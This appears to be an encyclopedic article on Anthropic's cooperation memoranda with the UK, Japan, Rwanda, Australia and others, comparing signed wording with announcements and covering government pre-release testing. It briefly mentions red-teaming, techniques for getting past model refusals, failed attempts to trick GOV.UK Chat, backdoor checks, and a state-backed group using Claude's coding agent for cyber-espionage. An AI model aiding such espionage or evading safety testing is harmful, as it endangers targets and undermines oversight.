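# Anthropic's agreements with governments outside the United States

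## The memorandum with the United Kingdom, February 2025

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, signed cooperation memoranda with six foreign governments during 2025 and 2026: the United Kingdom, Japan, Rwanda, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. The British memorandum, signed in February 2025, was the first, and some of the later ones borrow its wording.

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a signed statement of what two parties intend to do together. It usually can't be enforced in court, as a contract can, and it doesn't bind third parties, as a law does. If one side loses interest, the other can do little beyond complaining in public. Governments sign memorandums because they are quick, need no vote in parliament and commit no money, and because civil servants then know that a minister wants the cooperation.

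### How Britain came to test Claude

Part of the British memorandum concerns the work of an AI safety institute, a public body whose staff examine advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The UK founded the first one in November 2023, at the time of its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and put it inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute was needed because AI companies did most of the testing of the most advanced models themselves and nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require very sensitive national security knowledge that only governments have.

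The institute (UK AISI from here on) tests models in several ways, which it set out in its first account of its approach (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Its staff run large sets of questions through a model automatically. They bring in experts to try to break the model's safeguards (red-teaming). They study how much further a person with bad intentions gets with the model than with an ordinary web search, and they give models tools and a goal to see what they can do on their own. Testing done before the developer makes the model available to customers is called pre-release testing (official documents mostly say "pre-deployment"), and it gives the developer a chance to fix what the testers find before release. UK AISI is not a regulator. It never certifies a model as safe, and the developer decides whether to release it.

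Companies take part in government testing by choice. At Bletchley, the leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before launch. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said the public would no longer have to rely on firms "marking their own homework", The Independent reported. He thought binding requirements would probably have to come later. Within months, the AI Safety Institute reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing.

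Anthropic took part early, letting UK AISI test a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a step that MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* described as rare. It is less clear how deep the testers could go. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that their access was probably as shallow as it could be, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything more and the model card (the document a developer publishes with a new model) treated the techniques for getting past the model's refusals as internal. Testers without such techniques may miss abilities that users, with far more time, later find. The argument relies on what Anthropic didn't say, but the concern is reasonable. In October 2024 UK AISI and its American counterpart, the forerunner of today's CAISI, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release,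 as the US AI Safety Institute's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* record. Pre-release testing of Claude in Britain had therefore begun at least eight months before the two sides signed anything resembling a general agreement.

### The text, clause by clause

Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the memorandum on 13 February 2025. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is about a page long. The verb in each clause is the best guide to how much that clause requires.

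| Subject of the clause | Operative words | Kind of clause |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on government, economy and society | "has the potential to" | Belief |
| The opportunity before both parties | "recognise" | Belief |
| AI tools for public information and services online | "are collaborating to explore" | Intention |
| Better experiences for citizens | "The ambition is to" | Intention |
| Responsiveness, privacy and trust | "the government will prioritize" | Undertaking by the government |
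| Research with UK AISI on capabilities and security risks | "will continue" | Undertaking by both |
| Science, supply chains, start-ups, Economic Index | "intend to deepen" | Intention |

The opening section consists of statements of belief, apart from a "shared intention" to work together on the largest opportunities. Under the more substantive middle section, DSIT and Anthropic are to explore how advanced AI could improve the way people in the UK find government information and use services online, with the aim of advancing good practice in how the public sector deploys such systems. This section also contains the privacy undertaking, which only the government makes.

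The company's only remaining undertaking is on research with UK AISI. The two parties "will continue" their joint work on what AI systems can do and what security risks they carry, and will work together to reduce those risks. Although the wording is firm, the clause does not specify which models the institute sees, how much access it gets, or whether anyone publishes the findings. It also does not mention testing before release, so the company could give the institute access to a model a week after launch and still comply.

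The last section lists areas to explore. The first is scientific progress, which would combine Anthropic's models with Britain's research base and data. Another is "securing the supply chain for advanced AI" and the country's future infrastructure, which probably means chips, data centres and electricity, though the memorandum gives no detail. A third is help for start-ups and universities. The fourth, headed "situational awareness", concerns the Economic Index, Anthropic's data on how people use Claude across the economy, drawn from anonymised conversations. The government hoped to learn from it how AI is entering British workplaces. Anthropic had released the Index publicly that same week, so it gave up little by offering it, unless it meant to give Britain more detailed data than the public gets, which the memorandum does not commit it to do.

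Anthropic's announcement used slightly stronger wording than the signed text. It said that the collaboration "will" draw on the Economic Index and "will" establish best practices, and that the two sides were "committed to developing robust safeguards". In the signed text, the Index is something to explore, and the aim is to advance best practices.

The memorandum is "voluntary, not legally binding, and without prejudice to any binding agreements", according to one of its two closing sentences. Either side may therefore withdraw and no court will hear a complaint, but any contract the parties have signed elsewhere remains in force. The other closing sentence says that the text "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". This is clumsily worded, but it must mean that signing neither wins Anthropic government contracts nor rules them out. British departments buy under the Procurement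 Act 2023, and a minister could hardly have promised a company work in a document like this one. By March 2026 the government had also signed AI memoranda with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Cohere, according to *Government Departments* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to parliament by the minister Kanishka Narayan.

### A new name for the institute

The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* made the memorandum public on 14 February. It also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change Kyle announced at the Munich Security Conference. The release described the institute's focus as serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which was to work with the Home Office, and would not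 look at bias or freedom of speech. Further down, the release presented the agreement with Anthropic as the work of a new Sovereign AI unit, which was to seek similar agreements with other companies.

Meyer (2025), in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, treated the two events as one and interpreted them as Britain aligning itself with the new Trump administration. Both countries had just declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit, where Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. Meyer thought the institute had dropped its work on societal harms and, apparently, on the danger of people losing control of AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, told him that a range of harms might now go unaddressed. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI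 Safety Institute transition* instead criticised the UK institute for moving towards defence work with models that have their own security weaknesses.

The government denied that it had changed course. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that security had been the focus from the start. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) gave fuller reasons in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that the country could not seize the opportunity of AI without reducing the risks, and that the new name matched what the public expects of such a body. He said other DSIT programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, would deal with bias. He added that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that the government could not ignore them.

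That letter answers Meyer on loss of control, but on societal harms Meyer was right and "won't change" was inaccurate. The founding paper had listed societal impacts among four priorities for early evaluations, and the AI Safety Institute had done work on them. In one experiment it published in February 2024, researchers asked a language model for career advice for invented teenagers. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less well off, it did so 13% of the time and mostly suggested becoming a historian.

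### The GOV.UK assistant

The main thing Anthropic and the British government built under the memorandum was a careers adviser, which took a while to appear. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked about progress. The minister's reply (Clark, 2025, in *Artificial Intelligence*) was about strategic capabilities and economic advantage and named no project.

By then the procurement was under way. In March 2025 DSIT had announced a "National AI Tender" for an AI agent on GOV.UK, the government's website. Such an agent carries out tasks for a person as well as answering questions. DSIT's *National AI Tender for frontier AI companies* (2025) laid out three stages. In the first, "Scan", officials had already worked with AI vendors to learn what the technology could do. A pilot on careers and education for people aged 16 to 34 would follow in 2025/26, and then a national service, with a decision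 between stages on whether to continue. DSIT wanted companies with their own large language models, and told consultancies and software integrators that this early engagement was not relevant to them unless they joined another bidder.

In August it asked such companies to lend specialists for six to twelve months to build a prototype. The government would own the product and might offer it nationwide from late 2027, according to the UK government's *AI helpers could coach people into careers and help them move home*. The formal notice, DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), gave these terms:

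- an open competition, with bids due by 12 September 2025
- an estimated value of £0
- estimated dates of 1 October 2025 to 1 October 2026, with a possible extension to 1 April 2027
- an award on technical evaluation, there being no price to compare

Anthropic was to work on the pilot for free. *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion Procurement* (2025), which the trade association techUK wrote for its members, says that the pilot was pro bono but had a "clear pathway to production deployment", and that paid contracts for supporting work would probably follow. It also describes the pilot as a chance for a large AI company to set the template for AI in public services.

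On 27 January 2026 the government announced that Anthropic would help build and pilot the assistant. How Anthropic won the competition is not public. Neither party disclosed other bidders or scores, and in March 2026 DSIT's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* procurement page still listed only the two notices from 2025, with no award notice. Anthropic's announcement called the assistant one of the first major outcomes of its work with DSIT since the memorandum. That seems slightly at odds with the memorandum, which was to have no bearing on procurement. It does not necessarily mean that anyone broke a rule, but a firm that has spent months discussing AI in public services with a department will know more about what the department wants than a firm that first reads about it in a tender notice.

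The assistant is meant to give jobseekers career advice, help them find training and direct them to the right service. It retains context between visits, which makes data protection more important than in an ordinary chatbot. Use is optional, according to the UK government's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*. Anthropic's announcement adds that users control what the system remembers and can opt out at any time, and that UK data protection law applies to their personal data. Neither document says where the conversations would be stored, for how long, or whether Anthropic could use them to improve its models. Anthropic's engineers are to work alongside the Government Digital Service (GDS), the civil service team that runs GOV.UK, so that the government can eventually maintain the system without them.

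This tool is separate from GOV.UK Chat, which GDS built to answer questions from published government guidance. GOV.UK Chat first used OpenAI's models, but GDS had moved it to Claude by January 2026, according to PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026). In a House of Lords answer, *Electronic Government* (2025), Baroness Lloyd said the criteria for choosing a model were performance, security, data protection, cost and fit with government standards. In reply to another question, about whether ministers knew when they chose Anthropic that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, she said GDS recognised the importance of ethical, legal and data protection considerations.

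Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports on two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked the system roughly 26,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, and all 508 attempts to trick the system into harmful or inappropriate answers failed. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average, which was slower than the team wanted.

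Nothing comparable exists for the jobseekers' assistant. The government said in a January 2026 release that a pilot would probably begin "later this year". Yet by 16 March the digital government minister had told parliament that GDS was already running the pilot, that it would conclude soon, and that an evaluation would follow (Murray, 2026, *Government Departments*). The government did not explain the difference in either statement. It may have been referring in January to a trial with the public, and Murray to building and testing a prototype, which would fit the October 2025 start date in the tender.

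Murray's answer appears to be the last official statement on the pilot. In June, the Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reported that scaling up AI pilots across government had been slow and that officials would move to fewer, larger projects. It did not mention the assistant. The tender's twelve-month term ended on 1 October 2026 unless DSIT or its successors used the extension. In November, the Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026) announced AI tools that government engineers will build with Liverpool City Region to guide young people into jobs, apprenticeships and training, which is close to the original brief of the GOV.UK assistant. It is unclear whether the Liverpool tools continue the assistant, replace it or are unrelated to it.

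### Customer and examiner

With Claude inside GOV.UK, the British government was using Anthropic's product through GDS while testing Anthropic's models through UK AISI, and until July 2026 one secretary of state was responsible for both. The objection is that a department that has put Claude in front of the public has reason to fear a damaging report on it, and officials receiving a year of free engineering have reason not to annoy the company providing it. The institute's founding paper promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". That independence could suffer even without a minister suppressing a finding, if testers chose gentler questions or published later.

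A decent reply to this objection is that UK AISI does not license models, so it cannot grant approval as a favour. GDS has already switched from one supplier's models to another's, so it is not a captive customer. A government that relies on Claude also has more reason than most to learn about the model's faults, ideally before the public does. And the testing seems to have had effects. In March 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contained specific, measurable deliverables. In the answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) named none, but pointed to the GOV.UK assistant and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each fixed dozens of vulnerabilities before releasing models, thanks to UK AISI.

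This would be more reassuring if outsiders could check it. Narayan did not list the faults, and he spoke for a government that is both Anthropic's customer and its examiner. The reply also omits the institute's dependence on Anthropic for access, which lapsed for a time in September 2026. Anthropic provides free access and free engineering out of goodwill, and the memorandum cannot guarantee either because it is not legally binding.

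In July 2026 a new prime minister abolished DSIT and nominally separated the two roles. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moved GDS to the enlarged culture department and UK AISI to the Cabinet Office. But the Cabinet Office also took charge of AI adoption across the civil service, so the examiner now shares a department with the officials responsible for increasing AI use.

In September 2026 Onwurah wrote to Narayan, by then minister for AI, in the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient. She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a senior role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this "a clear conflict of interest"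 and asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it.

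## Japan, the European Union and Iceland in 2025

Anthropic's next agreement with a state AI safety institute was a memorandum of cooperation, much the same kind of document as an MOU. Amodei signed it with the Japan AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) in Tokyo on 29 October 2025. It covered only the evaluation of AI models, while the British memorandum ranged from government websites to supply chains.

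### The Japanese institute

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, three months after Britain founded its own, but organized it differently. According to an overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), twelve ministries and agencies and five research and technology bodies take part. The secretariat sits inside IPA, a public IT agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo. The institute studies evaluation methods, helps write standards, collects what Japanese companies and universities learn about AI safety, and deals with its counterparts abroad.

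Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) was not testing advanced models when it signed with Anthropic, according to *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, a set of Cabinet Office slides from early 2026 on strengthening the institute. It had 31 staff, some of them shared with other bodies, and 380 million yen from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. The slides put the British institute at about 200 people, with initial funding of £100 million. With these resources, Japan AISI had produced guides for companies but had not been able to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, and nobody there was checking models for hidden backdoors. The institute did publish datasets and a testing tool under its own name, but the datasets came from a national research institute and the tool from contractors such as NEC.

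### What the memorandum covers

The full text of the memorandum does not appear to be public. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), a short notice of the signing, gives the title, the date and a summary in Japanese and English. In the English summary, the two sides agree to share knowledge, including best practice, on "methods for companies to evaluate" AI models' capabilities, limitations and risks. They will also keep exchanging views on where the technology is going and support work on "internationally applicable tools and benchmarks".

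The official descriptions of that last item differ. According to the English summary, the two sides support "collaboration on the exploration of" such tools, while according to the Japanese one, they support the study of common standards. The Cabinet Office of Japan lists the development of tools and benchmarks among the main areas of cooperation. Developing a benchmark (a fixed test that gives a model a score) takes much more work than exploring one, and outsiders can't tell which the parties agreed to without the signed text.

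None of these descriptions mentions Japan AISI having access to Anthropic's models, before or after release. The words "for companies" suggest that the memorandum is mostly about how developers test their own systems. Later documents also suggest that the institute had no such access. On 19 December 2025, seven weeks after the signing, a subcommittee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) urged that the institute become a body that developers entrust with pre-release evaluations. The Cabinet Office slides that quote this proposal list privileged access to top models for the British institute and pre-release testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for the American one, but neither for the Japanese institute. In March 2026, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) still concluded that Japan "needs to explore cooperation to conduct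 AI safety assessments", which the institute is unlikely to have written if it had obtained access the previous October.

This was perhaps a sensible place for an institute of thirty people to start. The institute writes guides on evaluation, so it can use a developer's knowledge of the subject. It couldn't yet test a model, so early access to one would have been of limited use.

### The Tokyo office

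Anthropic signed the agreement the same week it opened its Tokyo office, its first in the Asia-Pacific region. Anthropic reported that Amodei also met Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi and spoke to members of an LDP committee on digital policy, and that the company hosted an event for more than 150 start-ups. It also joined the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which supports a framework for advanced AI that the G7 began under Japan's presidency in 2023. When it appointed Hidetoshi Tojo to run its Japanese business, Anthropic had said the office would bring it closer to policymakers as well as customers.

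The Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Courtesy Call from Anthropic CEO Amodei* (2025) records the meeting in one sentence, but the Cabinet Office slides give more detail. Prime Minister Takaichi thanked Amodei for cooperating on safety with Japan AISI, on the government's own use of AI, and on support for start-ups. She hoped for further investment, such as a development centre in Japan. Of these, the summary of the memorandum includes only the cooperation on safety, so she evidently expected more from Anthropic than the institute's agreement covers.

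### Results so far

Anthropic and Japan AISI do not seem to have released any joint test, benchmark or publication. The institute's March 2026 report covers the memorandum in one short paragraph, which records only the signing. The report describes other work in more detail, including an open-source evaluation tool from September 2025 and a task force of about ten companies that discussed how to improve it. The institute's July 2026 overview does not mention Anthropic.

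Information can be exchanged without a public record. One page of the Cabinet Office slides covers Anthropic's reports on criminals and spies who used Claude. In one case, from September 2025, a group backed by the Chinese government used the company's coding agent to run most of a cyber-espionage campaign, with people doing only 10–20% of the work. Japanese officials placed this next to their case for a larger institute. But Anthropic had published the report, so the officials could have read it without a memorandum.

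The institute may become a more demanding partner. In December 2025 Takaichi told ministers to aim for a staff of 200, on the British model, and the government set aside 8.8 billion yen from a supplementary budget to strengthen it. The plan includes a study of how to evaluate advanced models, including foreign ones, before release. In March 2026 the institute still had about 30 people. Two months later it signed a memorandum with OpenAI similar to the one with Anthropic. The OpenAI memorandum also covers cybersecurity, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026), while the summary of Anthropic's does not mention it. By June, according to the Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the government had drafted a revised AI plan that called for closer cooperation with developers. The government had in mind Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model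 open only to approved users, to which Japan and other countries had requested access.

### The European code of practice

On 21 July 2025, three months before the Tokyo signing, Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its name is on the list of signatories kept by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The code has much more law behind it than the Tokyo agreement. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places broadly stated duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, meaning models like Claude that can do many different kinds of task, and the code describes in more detail how a company can meet them. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with contributions from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the Maltese regulator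 IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission published it on 10 July 2025.

The code has three chapters, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) ties to two articles of the Act:

| Chapter | Providers it concerns | What a signatory does | Article of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | All | Documents each model on a standard form | 53 |
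| Copyright | All | Adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law | 53 |
| Safety and Security | Those with the most advanced models | Assesses and reduces "systemic risks" under a written framework | 55 |

Systemic risks are the dangers that come with the most advanced models, such as help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) says that providers who sign "signal their intent to adhere", wording much like that of a memorandum. The law firm Paul, Weiss advised clients that the code itself creates no legally binding obligations. But the Act binds companies whether they sign or not. Signatories get a simpler way to prove that they comply, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it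 has to show in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta is not a signatory, but the Act still applies to its models.

Signing the code was probably less of a burden for Anthropic than it would be for a company with no safety procedures. Anthropic wrote in its statement that the frameworks the code requires build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its more capable models need. It also asked for flexibility, since it had revised that policy several times in under two years as it learned what worked, and it wanted industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum to help set evaluation standards. The request is reasonable while the science is young, but a company that prefers to write the details itself would likely ask for the same thing. Anthropic can change its own policy whenever it likes, but it has to answer to a regulator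 if it weakens the framework it uses to comply with the AI Act.

### What the AI Office can demand

That regulator is the AI Office, a part of the Commission. The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to IDPC, the office could begin enforcing them on 2 August 2026 for new models, and can do so from August 2027 for models that were on the market before the duties took effect.

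The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, gives the Commission these powers over providers of general-purpose models:

- It can require documents and any further information it needs to check compliance (Article 91).
- It can evaluate a model itself, and request access to it for that purpose, including to source code, if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating systemic risk (Article 92).
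- It can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93).
- It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

Neither the British nor the Japanese institute has legal powers like the EU's. UK AISI can examine Claude only with Anthropic's permission, whereas the EU can fine the company for refusing. But the Act only requires Anthropic to comply. It doesn't give the EU the benefits governments seek through memoranda, such as free engineers for a public website or joint research with Anthropic's staff. The EU's legal powers also didn't prevent a dispute with Anthropic in 2026 over access to Mythos.

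### Offices in Europe

In November 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced offices in Paris and Munich, adding to those in London, Dublin and Zurich. It had tripled its staff in Europe, the Middle East and Africa within a year, and its annualised revenue there had grown more than ninefold. Tech.eu's *Anthropic to open offices in Paris and Munich* (2025) reported a European workforce of nearly 200 and a regional headquarters in Dublin. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) added Milan, its sixth European office.

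These are mainly sales offices. The company's stated purposes for Paris and Munich included commercial growth, "policy collaboration" and partnerships, but all three regional heads it named have commercial jobs, and two had worked at Google or its cloud business. The Milan announcement is mostly about Italian customers, with a passage on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah had spoken at the encyclical's presentation. Unlike the Tokyo office, none of these offices opened with a government memorandum.

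Anthropic has not said how many policy staff it employs in Europe, but a job advertisement gives some idea of what they do. For a policy post in Paris with a salary of €215,000 to €255,000, Anthropic wanted someone who had worked on campaigns to change policy in France and who would deal with governments across Southern Europe as the company grew. At that salary, the company presumably expects some influence on how European governments treat it. This is ordinary lobbying, and Anthropic has more reason to pay for it now that it answers to the AI Office.

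### Teachers in Iceland

On 4 November 2025 Anthropic and Iceland's Ministry of Education and Children announced a pilot that would give teachers access to Claude. Anthropic called it "one of the world's first comprehensive national artificial intelligence education pilots" (Min, 2025, *Anthropic to bring its AI to hundreds of teachers in Iceland*). Teachers would use Claude to plan lessons, adapt material to different pupils and do administrative work, and would receive training and technical support. The education minister, Guðmundur Ingi Kristinsson, called the project a leap and said the government was also mindful of harm. The government did not disclose the cost.

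The European Trade Union Committee for Education (ETUCE), which represents teachers' unions, thought the announcement misleading and published a correction. It drew on information from Iceland's education directorate and from the Icelandic Teachers' Union, which had helped design the pilot and recruit for it. ETUCE's *Iceland’s AI Pilot in Education* gives these terms:

- six months, from October 2025 to April 2026
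- Claude for about 260 teachers in upper secondary and vocational schools, 14% of the teachers at that level
- Google's Gemini for about 300 teachers in primary and lower secondary schools, 5% of the teachers there
- voluntary participation, with no required amount of use and no compulsory training
- a short survey every few weeks

On those figures, Claude reached roughly 3% of Iceland's school teachers, and more of the participants used Google's product than Anthropic's. When Anthropic later announced its Rwandan partnership, it still described the Icelandic pilot as "giving teachers across the nation access to Claude". Most readers would take that to mean a far larger scheme, though the participants may well have been spread across the country. ETUCE has its own reasons to criticize technology companies, and its statement ends with a warning about profit-driven interests in schools. But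 its numbers are specific, and nothing in the official announcement contradicts them, since "hundreds of teachers" is accurate for 260.

The Icelandic union was more positive than ETUCE. Guðjón Hreinn Hauksson, who chairs its association of upper secondary teachers and took part, called it "a really exciting and interesting project". He said that the group included experts and complete beginners, and that they asked hard questions about ethics, data privacy and teaching.

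Neither Anthropic nor ETUCE appears to have reported the survey results, and it is unclear whether Iceland kept either product after April 2026. The directorate had said that it would judge the pilot's effects before deciding whether schools should use such tools. It can learn from the surveys whether teachers liked Claude and what they used it for. But the surveys are a poor way to find out whether pupils learned more, one of the aims Anthropic announced, because the teachers volunteered and each chose how much to use the tool. They also cannot show whether Claude or Gemini is the better tool for teachers, because the two went to different kinds of school.

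## Agreements with Rwanda, Australia, South Korea and Singapore in 2026

Anthropic's work with Rwanda also began with teachers. In November 2025, the same month as the Icelandic pilot, the company announced an education partnership in Rwanda with ALX, which runs technology training across Africa. A memorandum with the Rwandan government in February 2026 extended the work to health and the civil service. Anthropic then signed agreements with Australia, South Korea and Singapore. Only Australia seems to have published the text of its agreement, so information about the other three is limited to what the parties announced.

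| Country | Date in 2026 | Signatories | Duration | Signed text public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | February | Not announced | Three years | Apparently not |
| Australia | 1 April | Tim Ayres, Dario Amodei | None stated | Yes |
| South Korea | 17 June | Not announced | Not announced | Apparently not |
| Singapore | 14 October | Chng Kai Fong, Benjamin Mann | Not announced | Apparently not |

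### Rwanda

*Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, by Anthropic and Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, describes the memorandum as having three parts: health, software development in government, and education.

On health, Anthropic will support the country's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its efforts to reduce malaria and deaths in childbirth. Neither party has explained what the support will involve. Countries reduce cervical cancer mainly through vaccination, screening and treatment, so Claude could help with records or with training health workers, but this is a guess.

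The second part, which is more definite, gives developers across government institutions Claude and Claude Code, the company's tool for writing software, along with training and API credits, which pay for other programs' use of Claude. Anthropic did not state the value of the credits.

The education part of the new memorandum has the firmest numbers, but it only "formally codifies" what Anthropic had agreed to the previous autumn. That agreement includes 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators, AI training for public servants, and a learning assistant built on Claude for eight African countries.

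Both releases quote the ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, in different words, and only Anthropic's version includes better health among her aims for AI. An editor may just have cut it from the ministry's version, but health is also the area where the memorandum has the least detail.

Neither account mentions testing models for dangerous abilities, which makes Rwanda's memorandum the exception among the six. It is closer to an aid programme. Like a lot of aid in kind, it also helps the giver, because developers who build public services with Claude Code for three years will have to pay for it or retrain once the free credits run out. Britain moved GOV.UK Chat from OpenAI's models to Claude, which suggests that switching is possible, at least for a government with its own strong engineering team. The training Rwanda is getting with its licences should help it build such a team.

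### What Australia signed

Ayres, the minister for industry and science, signed the agreement for Australia on the day Amodei met the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, in Canberra. *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic* (Ayres and Charlton, 2026) describes it as the first arrangement under the National AI Plan, which the government launched in late 2025.

The memorandum, which the Australian Government (2026) published in full, covers many of the same subjects as the British one: a safety institute, the Economic Index, supply chains, start-ups and the civil service. Many of its clauses have no main verb. They list activities, such as forecasting what infrastructure AI will need in the region, under an introductory line in which the parties "intend to cooperate and align efforts in the following ways". Each listed activity is therefore an intention, even if its wording sounds more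 definite.

A few clauses have Anthropic as their subject. The company "will also explore" expanding in Australia and working with its universities. It "recognises" that the country needs more energy supply and transmission, and "intends to take steps" so that local industry and researchers benefit from access to its infrastructure. It "will promote and support" training for workers. One odd item among the possible projects with the Australian Public Service is "ensuring Anthropic models reflect democratic values", with no indication of who would judge that or how.

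The firmest commitment concerns data centres. On 23 March, nine days before the signing, the government released its expectations of companies that build data centres and AI infrastructure. Anthropic "will align its Australian operations with those expectations". Because the expectations are public, an outsider could check whether the company meets them, which is rare in these memoranda. According to the ministers' release, the commitment applies to "any future" operations. At the time, Anthropic was only exploring investments in Australian data centres, and if it never builds or commissions one, the commitment will require little of it.

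At the end of the Australian memorandum, the parties state that it "is not intended to have legal effect". It gives Anthropic no preference in procurement, grants or regulatory decisions, and the government remains free to make similar arrangements with other companies. The equivalent British sentence covers only procurement. The Australian wording is better, because a company like Anthropic may want favours from a regulator as much as contracts.

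The text of the memorandum includes no sum of money, and the largest sum Anthropic announced with it was AUD 3 million. Rintoul nevertheless reported a value in the billions in *Anthropic seals new multi-billion dollar deal with Albanese government*.

### What only the announcement promised

Anthropic (2026) published its own account of the Australian memorandum on 31 March, US time. Both documents are public, so readers can compare them line by line.

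| Subject | Signed text | Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Findings about models | Exchanges "to promote a shared understanding" | "We will share our findings" |
| Evaluations | Not mentioned | Anthropic will "participate in joint safety and security evaluations" |
| University research | Anthropic "will also explore opportunities" | Anthropic will "collaborate on research" |
| Economic Index | "Drawing on" it to study the economy | Anthropic "will share" data with the government |
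| Data centres | Anthropic "will align its Australian operations" | Anthropic is "exploring investments" in line with the expectations |
| Support for research | No sum | AUD 3 million in API credits |

The safety clause shows most clearly how the signed text differs from the announcement. It provides only for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety and security institutions, including Australia's AI Safety Institute, so that both sides understand emerging capabilities, opportunities and risks. Anthropic could satisfy this by sending someone to Canberra once a year to explain a model card it had already published. To keep the promise in the announcement, it would have to tell the institute what it has found out about its models, which the signed clause allows but does not require.

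Joint evaluations are a bigger addition, because the institute's staff would need access to a model, time and some say over the questions. The signed text does not use the words "evaluation" or "testing". It also contains no promise to hand over Economic Index data, although the parties could hardly draw on the Index without some of it.

Anthropic also wrote that the Australian arrangement "mirrors" those it has with safety institutes in the US, the UK and Japan, "where early access and technical information sharing" had helped governments. That is true of the British and American institutes, but the Japanese one does not seem to have had early access. The memorandum with Australia does not provide for early access.

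The signed commitment on data centres is stronger than the announced one, so Anthropic did not overstate every commitment. But the safety promises that sound most valuable, shared findings and joint evaluations, appear only in the announcement.

Although no court would enforce either document, a signed text records what both governments and companies agreed to, whereas an announcement records one side's plans, which that side can change without asking anybody. An Australian official who complains in 2027 that no joint evaluation has taken place will find nothing in the memorandum to support the complaint. The ministers' release summarises the clause fairly, claiming only that Anthropic intends to work with the institute "on understanding cutting-edge AI capabilities". GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) was less careful, because it attributed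 the promises to Anthropic but presented them as the centre of the memorandum.

The AUD 3 million is the value of Claude usage, which the recipients cannot spend on salaries or laboratory equipment. The Australian National University (ANU, 2026) describes the programme as providing API credits. These presumably cost Anthropic less to provide than their price. The other recipients are the Murdoch Children's Research Institute, the Garvan Institute of Medical Research and Curtin University.

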